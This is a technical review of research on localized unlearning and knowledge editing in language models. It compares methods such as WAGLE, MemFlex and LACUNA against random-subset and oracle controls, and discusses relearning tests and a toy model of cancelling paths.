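In the main task, Guo and colleagues edited a model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport. Every choice of components gave nearly perfect results on the prompt used in training, so this test can't be used to compare them.

They then asked the same question in multiple-choice form, with four sports as options. The lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods in the main comparison, which focuses on causal tracing and whole-model training. In the appendix, the lookup edits also beat all the other baselines, including random MLPs, though the text does not give the size of that lead. This result is still some of the best evidence that a mechanistic localization can beat an equal-sized control.

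When the task was to relabel every player of one sport as a golfer, most methods performed about equally well, though the lookup edits did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. This may be because a single rule, such as answering "golf" instead of "basketball", covers the whole task. Components in the extraction stage could apply that rule without changing the information retrieved about each athlete.

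On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions. They also did best on paraphrases, except when Guo and colleagues edited 64 facts in four batches, where editing random components worked better. Side effects differed less, though the other methods changed similar, unrelated facts slightly more often than the lookup edits did.

#### A random control that did not learn

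A separate experiment removed every basketball player's sport from the model's knowledge without teaching it a new answer. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right answer for these players, so lower is better. The last two show accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
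|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching, the model never gives the right answer on the original prompt but still picks it on 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions, a problem that Guo and colleagues predicted. The three subsets that contain all the lookup MLPs reduce this to between 11% and 28%, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the lookup MLPs need to be trainable, while freezing everything else adds only 8.6 points over training the whole model.

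With random components, the model did not forget the fact even on the original prompt, so its 82.2% on multiple choice is not evidence about location. The learning rate is a likely cause of the failure to forget. Guo and colleagues tried six rates each for the lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the whole model, and noted that the best rate depended strongly on the localization. They reused the causal tracing rate for random components and the lookup MLP rate for random MLPs. The best rates for lookup and causal tracing differed by up to a factor of five.

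### Do the old facts return after retraining?

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. The relearning test, which Guo and colleagues took from earlier work by Deeb and Roger, is meant to detect this. They split the edited facts into two halves, retrain the model on the true answers for one half, and test it on the other. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so accuracy on the second half should stay low if the knowledge is gone. If the edit only blocked access to the knowledge, retraining on one half may restore access to all the facts.

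After retraining, accuracy on the held-out facts was as high as 63% for edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% for the lookup edits. Random guessing among the three possible sports would be right about a third of the time, so 20% is no sign of recovery.

The controls make this result less impressive. Guo and colleagues report in the appendix that editing random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was competitive with the lookup edits on this test. Causal tracing is thus an unusually bad choice here, and much of the gap between 63% and 20% would remain if random MLPs replaced the lookup ones. The test is also coarse, because the held-out half contains only 8 athletes in the smaller setting, where one athlete shifts accuracy by 12.5 points, and 32 in the larger.

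The relearning test did not distinguish the methods on the other tasks. After the edit replaced a whole sport with golf, every model regained 100% accuracy. Guo and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because a model that relearns that half the players play basketball can reasonably infer the rest. On CounterFact, no method recovered more than 7%.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to check whether the edited models still represented the old sport. The probes could read it from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, and least accurately after lookup edits. This comparison somewhat favours the lookup edits, because Guo and colleagues had chosen those layers by how well probes could read the sport from them. Even so, editing random MLPs was competitive in Gemma-2-9B.

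#### Random blocks of adjacent layers and other missing controls

The lookup MLPs for sports facts are adjacent and near the start of the model, whereas the random ones can come from anywhere. Perhaps any block of adjacent early MLPs would generalize as well to multiple-choice questions, because every later layer receives its output. Guo and colleagues did not test random blocks of adjacent layers. Gemma-7B has only 23 possible blocks of six adjacent layers, so a researcher could train each one separately. If the lookup layers beat the other 22, the p-value would be 1/23, or 0.043.

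They didn't fine-tune subsets of individual weights chosen by magnitude or gradient either. Attribution patching uses gradients, but it scores whole components by their activations. In another experiment, they selected individual weights by learning which ones to delete within each set of components. When the number of deleted weights was equal, deletions within the lookup components were the most robust on multiple-choice questions. But this experiment tests deletion, so it can't replace a gradient control for the fine-tuning results.

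The deletions also give only weak support to the two-stage explanation. Guo and colleagues learned which weights to delete within the components chosen by causal tracing, and this removed 0.11% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.15% in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% in the lookup MLPs. If causal tracing mainly targeted extraction, the extraction heads and MLPs should both have lost a clearly larger share of their weights than the lookup MLPs.

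### WAGLE: scoring weights with two gradients

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, select individual weights for unlearning. They ask how the loss on the forget set would change if a weight were scaled slightly and the model then readjusted to keep its performance on the retain set. With fᵢ for a weight's gradient on the forget set and rᵢ for its gradient on the retain set, their approximate answer is

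Sᵢ = θᵢfᵢ − rᵢfᵢ/γ

The first term is the gradient-times-weight score from SNIP. The second accounts for the readjustment, and γ is a rough estimate of the curvature of the retain loss. WAGLE trains the weights with the largest absolute scores.

Which rule this is depends largely on the value of γ. For example, two weights of 0.5 could each have a forget gradient of 0.02, while the first has a retain gradient of 0.001 and the second has a retain gradient of zero.

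| γ | Score of first weight | Score of second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | −19.99 | 0.01 |
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the small value, the first weight ranks far above the second because both datasets depend on it, which is an odd reason to choose a weight for unlearning. With the large value, the second term vanishes and WAGLE becomes the gradient-times-weight control. Jia and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ to remove fictional authors and hazardous knowledge, 10⁴ to remove the text of the Harry Potter books, and 10⁶ to reduce toxic answers. In the Harry Potter and toxicity tasks, WAGLE is therefore almost identical to the gradient-times-weight control, which takes little compute.

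They compared it with a random mask only on TOFU, a dataset of invented authors, where the model had to forget 10% of these authors. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NPO treats the answers to be forgotten as bad examples, and PO trains the model to say it doesn't know. Each cell gives the average scores for forgetting and retained knowledge, in that order, and higher is better for both. The original model scores 24.5 and 90.4.

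| Objective | Whole model | Random | Magnitude | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 51.6 / 81.2 | 49.5 / 80.9 | 24.9 / 90.2 | 53.5 / 81.3 |
| NPO | 95.8 / 56.2 | 95.5 / 42.3 | 26.7 / 89.6 | 96.0 / 61.9 |
| PO | 72.3 / 88.9 | 71.9 / 87.7 | 58.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 89.4 |

WAGLE beats the random mask on all six scores, by less than 4 points on five of them and by almost 20 on the other. Under GradDiff and NPO, the magnitude mask leaves the model nearly unchanged, which is the only reason it scores so well on retaining knowledge.

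The 20-point lead is hard to explain by location, because WAGLE works best when it trains 80% to 95% of the weights. At 80%, a random mask of the same size would contain about four fifths of the weights that WAGLE selects. The random mask also retained 14 points less than whole-model training, so that run may have gone wrong. Under the same objective, LoRA scored 68.0 on retention, higher than WAGLE, and 94.0 on forgetting, slightly lower than WAGLE.

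WAGLE updates relatively few query and key weights and more from the value, output and MLP matrices, and leaves the rest frozen. Testing a random mask that selects the same share of each matrix would show whether this distribution accounts for the smaller leads.

WAGLE's advantage over whole-model training was larger for hazardous knowledge. With NPO, MMLU accuracy after unlearning was 50.3% with WAGLE and 37.5% with whole-model training, and WAGLE also removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. A magnitude mask kept MMLU accuracy almost as high, at 49.5%, but removed less of the hazardous knowledge, with a forgetting score of 60.2 against WAGLE's 70.3. Jia and colleagues did not report a random mask for this task, so a random choice of weights might have given the same gain.

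### MemFlex: choosing modules by gradient direction

MemFlex selects modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. The direction test is lenient because Tian and colleagues set the cosine threshold between 0.92 and 0.96, which excludes only modules where the two gradients point in almost the same direction.

The test uses pairs of related facts, one to forget and one to keep. For an invented author, the model should forget the home address but remember the awards. For a real book, it should refuse to write a sequel but still discuss the plot. The table compares MemFlex with GradDiff training applied to all modules. Each cell gives the percentage forgotten, then the percentage retained.

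| Model and material | All modules | MemFlex |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, private facts | 90.4 / 66.0 | 83.0 / 81.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, private facts | 95.8 / 57.1 | 89.4 / 78.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, copyrighted books | 99.9 / 63.6 | 100.0 / 80.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B, copyrighted books | 99.9 / 55.6 | 99.3 / 80.3 |

On private facts, MemFlex retains more but also forgets less, so part of its advantage may come from weaker unlearning. The evidence for MemFlex is stronger on books, where it retains 17 to 25 points more at about the same level of forgetting.

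These results do not show that the choice of modules mattered, because Tian and colleagues did not train a random, magnitude or plain gradient subset of the same size. They also used a learning rate six times higher for MemFlex (3 × 10⁻⁴) than for every other method (5 × 10⁻⁵), which could affect both scores.

It is also unclear how much knowledge MemFlex removes. When asked how fans could reach one invented author, the unlearned model only repeated the word "her". That counts as forgetting the address, but a little retraining might bring it back. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues ran a relearning test. Tian and colleagues did test a change of wording by adding a standard instruction before each question, and MemFlex's results were more stable than those of training all modules.

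Newer work such as *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) also lacks a control with the same number of random neurons. *SIMU* uses integrated gradients to select MLP neurons and trains these together with the attention matrices. On TOFU with LLaMA-2-7B, this kept 78.0% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 72.3% for the same optimizer without the mask. But the model also answered more of the forget set correctly, 20.0% compared with 10.3%, and the two methods' overall scores were almost identical, at about 0.796. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, a later controlled experiment found that randomly chosen regions work equally well. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that even knowing where the knowledge was stored did not predict which intervention would work better.

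## Does an update work better when the true storage location is known?

As with the circuits discussed earlier, if a localized subset performs no better than a random one, the localization may have missed the right parameters, or the choice of parameters may hardly matter. Comparing more localization methods can't determine which explanation is correct, because nobody knows which parameters of an ordinary model hold a given fact.

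Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the knowledge themselves. They train the model on new facts, letting those facts change only a chosen subset of its parameters. This oracle subset is the one a perfect localization method would find. If unlearning works better in the oracle subset than in random subsets of the same size, location matters and better localization methods would help. If it works equally well in both, even perfect localization would not help, at least for knowledge planted this way.

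### Planted sentences as a test of localization methods

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted knowledge to check how well localization methods find it. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly chose 0.1% or 1% of the model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. A value vector contains the weights that connect one neuron in an MLP block's inner layer to the block's output.

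In Pythia 6.9B with 0.1% of the vectors trained, the best method was Hard Concrete, which learns a mask of the neurons needed to recite the sentence. It found 46% of the planted neurons when it selected as many neurons as had been planted, and 82% when it selected five times as many. Ranking neurons by activation found 34% and 60%, and random guessing found 0.1% and 0.5%. Even the best method missed more than half of the planted neurons when it selected only as many as had been planted, so a tie in an unlearning experiment could still come from poor localization.

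Chang and colleagues warn that some of the trained vectors may not contribute to the memory, so an oracle subset can be larger than necessary. In a second test, on sentences that the models had memorized in pretraining, they switched neurons off instead of training them, because a gradient-based edit can succeed even in neurons that don't store the memory. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected reduced accuracy on the target sentence by 58 points and on other memorized sentences by 15, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. They did not test whether unlearning works better when it is applied to the neurons that store the memory.

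### Random subsets against three localization methods

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that proposed SNIP) directly tested whether knowing the true storage location improves an update. The researchers again used TOFU's questions about fictitious authors, with 10% of the 4,000 questions to forget and the rest to keep. Before planting any answers in known locations, they compared existing localization methods with random selection in models that had learned all the answers through ordinary training.

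Lee and colleagues used each method to choose 10% of the value vectors, about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and trained those vectors with NPO. The Activations method multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. MemFlex and WAGLE normally score modules and individual weights, so they adapted both to score value vectors.

They used two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention. The first builds on extraction strength, which is the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself:

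ES = 1 − k / (length of the answer)

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must see before it produces the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, ES is 0.75. Forgetting is one minus the average ES on the forget set, and retention is the average ES on the retain set.

They first ran unlearning until the forgetting score was close to 1. They then mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and measured retention and forgetting for each mixture. AUES is the area under the resulting curve of retention against forgetting, so higher is better.

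The second measure, MU95, compares the methods at a fixed level of damage. Damage is measured by the drop in Model Utility, TOFU's overall score for preserved abilities. MU95 is the Forget Quality of the mixture whose Model Utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Forget Quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a model that was never trained on those authors. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

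| Selection | LLaMA-3.1-8B, AUES | LLaMA-3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo-2-7B, AUES | OLMo-2-7B, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of 3) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection has the best score in every column. On LLaMA, its AUES lead over WAGLE is smaller than the standard deviation between random subsets (0.005), so this comparison is a tie. On OLMo, the random subsets lead by at least 0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is much more convincing, although three subsets are too few for a rank test.

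The learning rates differed between subsets, unlike in most of the comparisons discussed earlier, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate until each run had forgotten almost everything. The random subsets used 6 × 10⁻⁵, MemFlex used 4 × 10⁻⁵, and Activations and WAGLE used 1 × 10⁻⁵. A shared rate of 10⁻⁵ might have left forgetting incomplete in the random runs and reversed the ranking.

Three further experiments on LLaMA compared WAGLE with random selection. In two of them, one with 5% of the vectors and one with a different unlearning objective, WAGLE's AUES was 0.005 higher but its MU95 was worse. In the third, which followed WAGLE's original procedure of training the top 80% of individual weights, random selection did better on both measures, with an AUES of 0.536 against 0.532 and an MU95 of −11.40 against −13.54. In WAGLE's own evaluation, which also used NPO on TOFU, the random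 mask had retained almost 20 points less, so this result strengthens the suspicion that something went wrong in that random run.

### The oracle experiment

The random subsets might have won only because all three methods looked in the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the retain set. The result has never seen the authors to be forgotten, so it is the ideal outcome of unlearning.
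2. Choose a random 10% of the value vectors as the target region, and train only these on the forget set. The listed settings also include a retain-set term in this step.
3. Choose another random 10% from outside the target region. Starting from the model produced by step 2, unlearn the forget set once by updating only the target region (oracle) and once by updating only the other region (random).

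The experiment covered two models, five random choices of regions and four unlearning objectives. WGA directly lowers the probability of the answers, with more weight on tokens the model is confident about. DPO works like NPO but also trains the model to prefer "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Each cell in the table gives the average for the random region, then the average for the oracle.

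| Objective | LLaMA-3.1-8B, AUES | LLaMA-3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo-2-7B, AUES | OLMo-2-7B, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 / 0.593 | −10.33 / −10.00 | 0.609 / 0.605 | −13.88 / −13.77 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | −9.45 / −8.56 | 0.638 / 0.639 | −14.19 / −14.33 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | −13.26 / −13.60 | 0.561 / 0.568 | −13.62 / −13.52 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | −13.75 / −13.64 | 0.437 / 0.439 | −12.95 / −13.62 |

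The oracle does better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the random region in seven, and every p-value is above 0.3. The p-values were computed by shuffling points between two trade-off curves, not by using the five pairs of regions as the sample, so the averages and their spread are more informative.

If the oracle and random runs are treated as independent, rough 90% confidence intervals based on the standard deviations rule out an oracle advantage in AUES of more than about 0.03 in all eight comparisons. Average AUES varies far more between objectives, by 0.13 on LLaMA and 0.20 on OLMo. The MU95 estimates are less precise. For NPO on LLaMA, the interval runs from about 1.1 points in favour of the random region to 2.9 in favour of the oracle.

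Lee and colleagues considered whether the unlearning objectives had failed to use the right location. All four specify what the model should do with the forget set, but not what values the weights should return to. They therefore tried a more direct objective on LLaMA, which trained every MLP block's output to match that of the ideal model from step 1. Updates to three random regions reproduced these outputs about as well as updates to the oracle region did. Only the oracle updates could have done this by undoing the planted change, so the random ones must have compensated for it by changing other neurons.

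The oracle and the random region also tied on synthetic personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the LUME dataset. With NPO and three seeds, AUES was 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random region.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that knowing the storage location does not always help. They cover only value vectors in MLP blocks, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge confined to a region may behave differently from knowledge learned by the whole model. The experiments also measure forgetting only by the model's answers and do not test whether retraining brings the facts back.

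### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* reached a more favourable conclusion about localization, using knowledge added during a much longer training run. It continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with 3.4 billion tokens of articles, posts and questions about 1,200 invented people. It divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the embeddings, normalization layers and last two transformer blocks. Text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text changed all the weights.

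Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorize enough of the data. The unlearning tests used email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers that the models had memorized. The forget set came from three groups of people and the retain set from the other three, so the weights that store the forget set make up 15% of the eligible weights and don't overlap with those that store the retain set.

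#### How precisely did existing methods hit the planted weights?

The researchers tested MemFlex and two other existing methods. SimNPO trains all the weights with a simplified version of NPO. AlphaEdit changes the down-projection matrices of a few early and middle MLP blocks, in directions meant to leave other knowledge intact. A fourth method, OracleGrad, applies GradDiff only to the weights where the researchers had stored the forget set.

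Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight changed more than a randomly chosen weight from outside the forget mask. Chance gives 0.5. The researchers scored the changes in several ways, such as by their size or by how far they reversed the planting, and reported each method's best result. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501 in every test, and SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516. OracleGrad couldn't change weights outside the forget mask, so its score of 0.910 to 0.915 mainly confirms that this restriction worked.

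Low precision did not prevent forgetting. The table shows the percentage of tokens the model still predicts correctly in the answers it was meant to forget, so lower is better. The last column shows the change in MMLU accuracy after the 7B model unlearned email addresses.

| Method | Email, 1B | Email, 7B | Phone, 1B | Phone, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 29.5 | +0.2 |
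| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 9.9 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 11.0 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad was best at making the 1B model forget email addresses and tied with MemFlex in the 7B model, but SimNPO was better at making both models forget phone numbers. After each of the three methods, the 7B model still predicted every token of the retained answers correctly, but it gave those answers a probability above 99% with OracleGrad and at most 25% with MemFlex. OracleGrad also preserved the 7B model's general knowledge better than SimNPO, which lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of data.

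#### Does the data resurface?

The researchers then retrained each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of people, whose data the model had also memorized. They asked for the forgotten data 200 times and counted the people, out of 100, whose data leaked at least once.

For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest people's data, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. *LACUNA* concludes that precise targeting is linked to real erasure. But for the numerical data, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, even though SimNPO's precision was barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, although its precision was 0.500. The link therefore depends heavily on the email results.

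#### The missing random control

*LACUNA* tests neither a random subset of the same size as the oracle subset nor GradDiff on the whole model. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, its budget and the location of its updates. It also differs from MemFlex in training length, with 200 epochs against 20. OracleGrad's better results could come from any of these differences, and freezing 85% of the eligible weights may alone explain the smaller loss on MMLU.

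The missing control would be easy to run on the released models, because 70% of the eligible weights belong to no group. Those weights could supply several random subsets as large as the oracle subset, each containing 15% of the eligible weights, though even one subset half that size would be informative. Each subset would be trained with GradDiff at its own tuned learning rate.

### A partial control on the same models

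*Storage Is Not Strategy* includes a random subset in its tests on *LACUNA*'s 7B model. It compares ten selection rules that each choose the same number of columns from the MLP blocks' down-projection matrices. One rule, called Storage, chooses the columns that a localization score links most strongly to the target knowledge. The final score is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other abilities, averaged over 12 runs.

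With NPO, Storage scored 5.84 and random selection 5.11. With SimNPO, they scored 1.49 and 1.04. Random selection ranked last of the ten rules under SimNPO and second to last under NPO. Localization seems to help here, but Storage is not the oracle subset. Each column has about 4,000 weights, and the planted weights are scattered at random, so the forget set's share of nearly every column is between 14% and 16%. No choice of columns can contain many more planted weights than a random choice.

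The advantage must therefore come from something else. Information may tend to be stored in columns that strongly affect the loss, in which case the gradient controls described earlier would be the right comparison. All the subsets also used the same optimizer settings, which could have put the random runs at a disadvantage.

The ranking also changed with the objective, although the planted weights stayed the same. A rule called Projected Causal came first under NPO and eighth under SimNPO, while a rule based on Fisher information rose from eighth to second. The results for GradDiff, the objective that OracleGrad used, don't include a random subset.

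On a dataset derived from TOFU, random selection beat Storage by 0.028 with NPO and by 0.155 with SimNPO, on a score with a much smaller range. It also beat Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE with both objectives. These findings independently support the first result of Lee and colleagues.

#### Where a fact is stored and where it is easiest to change

In its controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's ordinary weights or a LoRA adapter. A localization score distinguished the two storage locations with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, training about 6 million parameters in either the ordinary weights or an adapter.

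Training the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, but the better place to train was where the fact was stored for only 17. We would expect about half to match if the facts were split about evenly between the two places and training the adapter nearly always worked better. Differences in how easily parameters can be trained may therefore outweigh storage location. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of location among parameters of the same kind, which is what Lee and colleagues tested for.

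### Why the two conclusions differ

Lee and colleagues compared the oracle with random subsets of the same size, while *LACUNA* compared it with other unlearning methods. Both results can be correct, because OracleGrad may beat SimNPO and MemFlex even if a random subset trained with GradDiff would do as well as OracleGrad. If that untested random subset did much worse, the results would conflict, and four differences between the experiments might explain why.

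#### The unit of storage

Lee and colleagues planted facts in whole value vectors, so the oracle and random regions write to the output through entirely different neurons. *LACUNA* scattered its planted weights within every eligible matrix, so a random subset would contain other weights of the same neurons. Because those weights receive the same inputs or contribute to the same outputs as the planted ones, they should be good substitutes, and a random subset should match the oracle more easily in *LACUNA* than in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

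In preliminary tests, the model memorized the personal data about as well when training changed only whole attention heads and neurons as when it changed only scattered weights. The later experiments used only scattered weights, so they did not test whether unlearning works differently for whole heads and neurons.

#### How the knowledge was planted

In step 2 of the experiment by Lee and colleagues, everything outside the target region stayed frozen, so restoring that region's earlier values would give exactly the ideal model. The random region has no such solution. In *LACUNA*, training on ordinary text kept changing all the weights while the model learned the personal data. Resetting the planted weights would also undo some general training, and the other weights may now depend on their current values.

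Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (*Memorization Sinks*, 2025) observed this kind of reliance in small models trained on children's stories. They let repeated stories change only certain neurons and all other stories change only the rest. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories still made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. So confining knowledge to known parameters doesn't guarantee that removing them is harmless.

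This difference should also make the oracle less useful in *LACUNA*, so it can't explain a larger advantage there, but the length of training might. Lee and colleagues planted their facts in five epochs of fine-tuning, whereas the personal data in *LACUNA* appeared in many kinds of text and questions. Memories formed that way may be harder to suppress by changing other parts of the model, but neither experiment varied how long the model was trained on the planted information.

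#### Interference from retained knowledge

Localizing an update should limit damage to retained knowledge if that knowledge and the forgotten knowledge occupy different parameters. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole model on the retain set and then chose both the oracle region and the control region at random, so the two probably held similar amounts of retained knowledge. Updating the oracle region was therefore as likely to damage that knowledge as updating the control region.

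In *LACUNA*, the retained people's data has its own weights, which SimNPO can change but OracleGrad cannot. But avoiding those weights requires knowing where the *retained* data is, and a random subset of the unassigned weights would avoid them too. Comparing OracleGrad with updates to such a subset, and to a random subset of all the weights outside the forget mask, would show how much this protection helps.

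Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether separating knowledge makes it easier to remove. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and tried to separate biology from other topics to different degrees. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

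During the separation phase, biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. The model trained without those parameters on a random 10% of the other articles and updated all parameters as usual on the remaining 90%. This phase covered the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer it lasted, the more the model's final activations for biology differed from those for other topics.

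They then applied three unlearning methods without using any information about which parameters were reserved. They compared the damage to other topics once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the most separated models had about a quarter of the damage of the model without separation. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their starting values, the damage was lower by a factor of about 1.3, but the error ranges overlapped.

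The arrangement of knowledge in a model can therefore affect unlearning even when the update doesn't target where that knowledge is stored. This could account for some of the good retention scores in *LACUNA*, where the planting kept knowledge about the two sets of people apart. The evidence is limited because Wybitul and colleagues trained only one model at each level of separation, and their training procedure may have changed more than the separation. They also did not compare updates to the reserved parameters with updates to a random subset, so their results don't show that knowing the location would have helped further.

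#### Answers and recovery

Two updates can suppress an answer equally well and still differ in a relearning test. Suppose the planted weights add 3 to the score of someone's phone number. An update to those weights can remove this contribution, while an update elsewhere may leave it in place and lower the score of every phone number by 3. Neither model then outputs the number, but retraining on other people's phone numbers would remove the second model's general reduction, and the number could return.

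AUES and MU95 would not reveal this difference. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found it between two methods with almost identical accuracy on the forget set. After retraining, one recovered less of the forgotten knowledge. So the oracle could have erased more even though Lee and colleagues found a tie. But updating the right weights doesn't guarantee erasure. GradDiff only raises the loss on the forget set, and changes to the planted weights could do that by suppressing phone numbers in general.

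The strength of the recovery test also matters. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retraining on the forgotten examples recovers much more than retraining on indirect substitutes. In one setting, retraining recovered nothing from any unlearned model, so that result can't show how robust the methods are. The test in *LACUNA* used other people's data, so it was probably weak. The ties between SimNPO and OracleGrad on numerical data might disappear under a stronger test, and *LACUNA* suggests that its test may be too simple for the 7B model.

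Selected parameters don't always do better than random ones in recovery tests. In the unlearning experiments by Guo and colleagues, unlearning applied to random MLP blocks withstood retraining about as well as unlearning applied to the lookup blocks. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) removed classes from image models and measured how much of each class could still be recovered from the internal activations. On CIFAR-10, recovery differed by 0.6 percentage points between a mask of the weights with the largest gradients and a random mask of the same size. The two were statistically equivalent within a margin of 5 points (p < 0.001). On CIFAR-100, the differences were larger but changed direction between seeds.

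Neither of those experiments used an oracle subset, so we don't know whether updating the true location would have worked better. The most direct way to find out would be to apply the relearning test to Lee and colleagues' models, which already have matched oracle and random regions. The oracle and random updates would first have to reach the same level of forgetting. If the facts then returned more often after the random updates, location would matter for erasure even though it made no measurable difference to the answers.

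## What does a tie with a random subset show about the model's mechanism?

When Lee and colleagues planted facts in a known region, unlearning worked equally well there and in a random region. Knowing where a model stores something and knowing where to change it can therefore be separate matters. Experiments on localization address three questions:

1. Which parts of the model produce the behaviour now?
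2. Which parts can training change to alter the behaviour?
3. Which of those changes does the least damage to other abilities?

Comparing localized and random updates tests what training can change and with what side effects, whereas ablation and activation patching test which parts of the model currently produce the behaviour. The comparison is evidence about the current mechanism only if the parts that produce a behaviour are also the best ones to train, and this assumption can fail even in a very small model.

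### Two paths, two equally good updates

Take a model with two paths and the output

y = a × u + b × v

where u and v are the signals that the paths receive, and a and b are their weights. At the start a = 2 and b = 0. On the target prompts both signals equal 1, so the output is 2, and all of it comes through path A.

Suppose we want the output on these prompts to be 0. We can train path A until a = 0, or train path B until b = −2, which cancels path A. With a loss of y²/2, the gradient is y × u for a and y × v for b. Both gradients start at 2 and stay equal if the learning rates match, so the two runs have identical loss curves.

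| Output | Original (a = 2, b = 0) | Path A trained (a = 0, b = 0) | Path B trained (a = 2, b = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompts (u = 1, v = 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Target prompts, path A removed | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Target prompts, path B removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other prompts with u = 1, v = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other prompts with u = 0, v = 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Removing path A from the original model eliminates the output and removing path B changes nothing, so path A holds the mechanism. Training the two paths, however, gives a tie. The damage from training depends on the other prompts. If the model's other abilities use only u, training path A destroys them and training path B leaves them intact, so the path that produces the behaviour is the worse one to change. The opposite holds if they use only v.

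After path B has cancelled path A, path A still contributes 2, so the old output could return in a relearning test.

The cancellation works only because v is nonzero on the target prompts. If v were 0 there, no value of b could change the output. A tie therefore shows that path B receives a usable signal and can affect the answer. Many transformer components meet both conditions, because each block adds its output to a vector that all later blocks receive.

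A random subset of scattered weights is even less informative about the mechanism than path B. A random 1% of a model's weights includes about 1% of the weights in each component, so it normally contains part of the mechanism. A tie could mean that training changed the mechanism through a few of its own weights. Drawing the control from outside the localized components, as Nur'aini and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity.

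### Why a successful edit doesn't confirm a location

Researchers often support a localization by editing the model at the suggested location and checking that its behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how strongly a successful edit supports the localization. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

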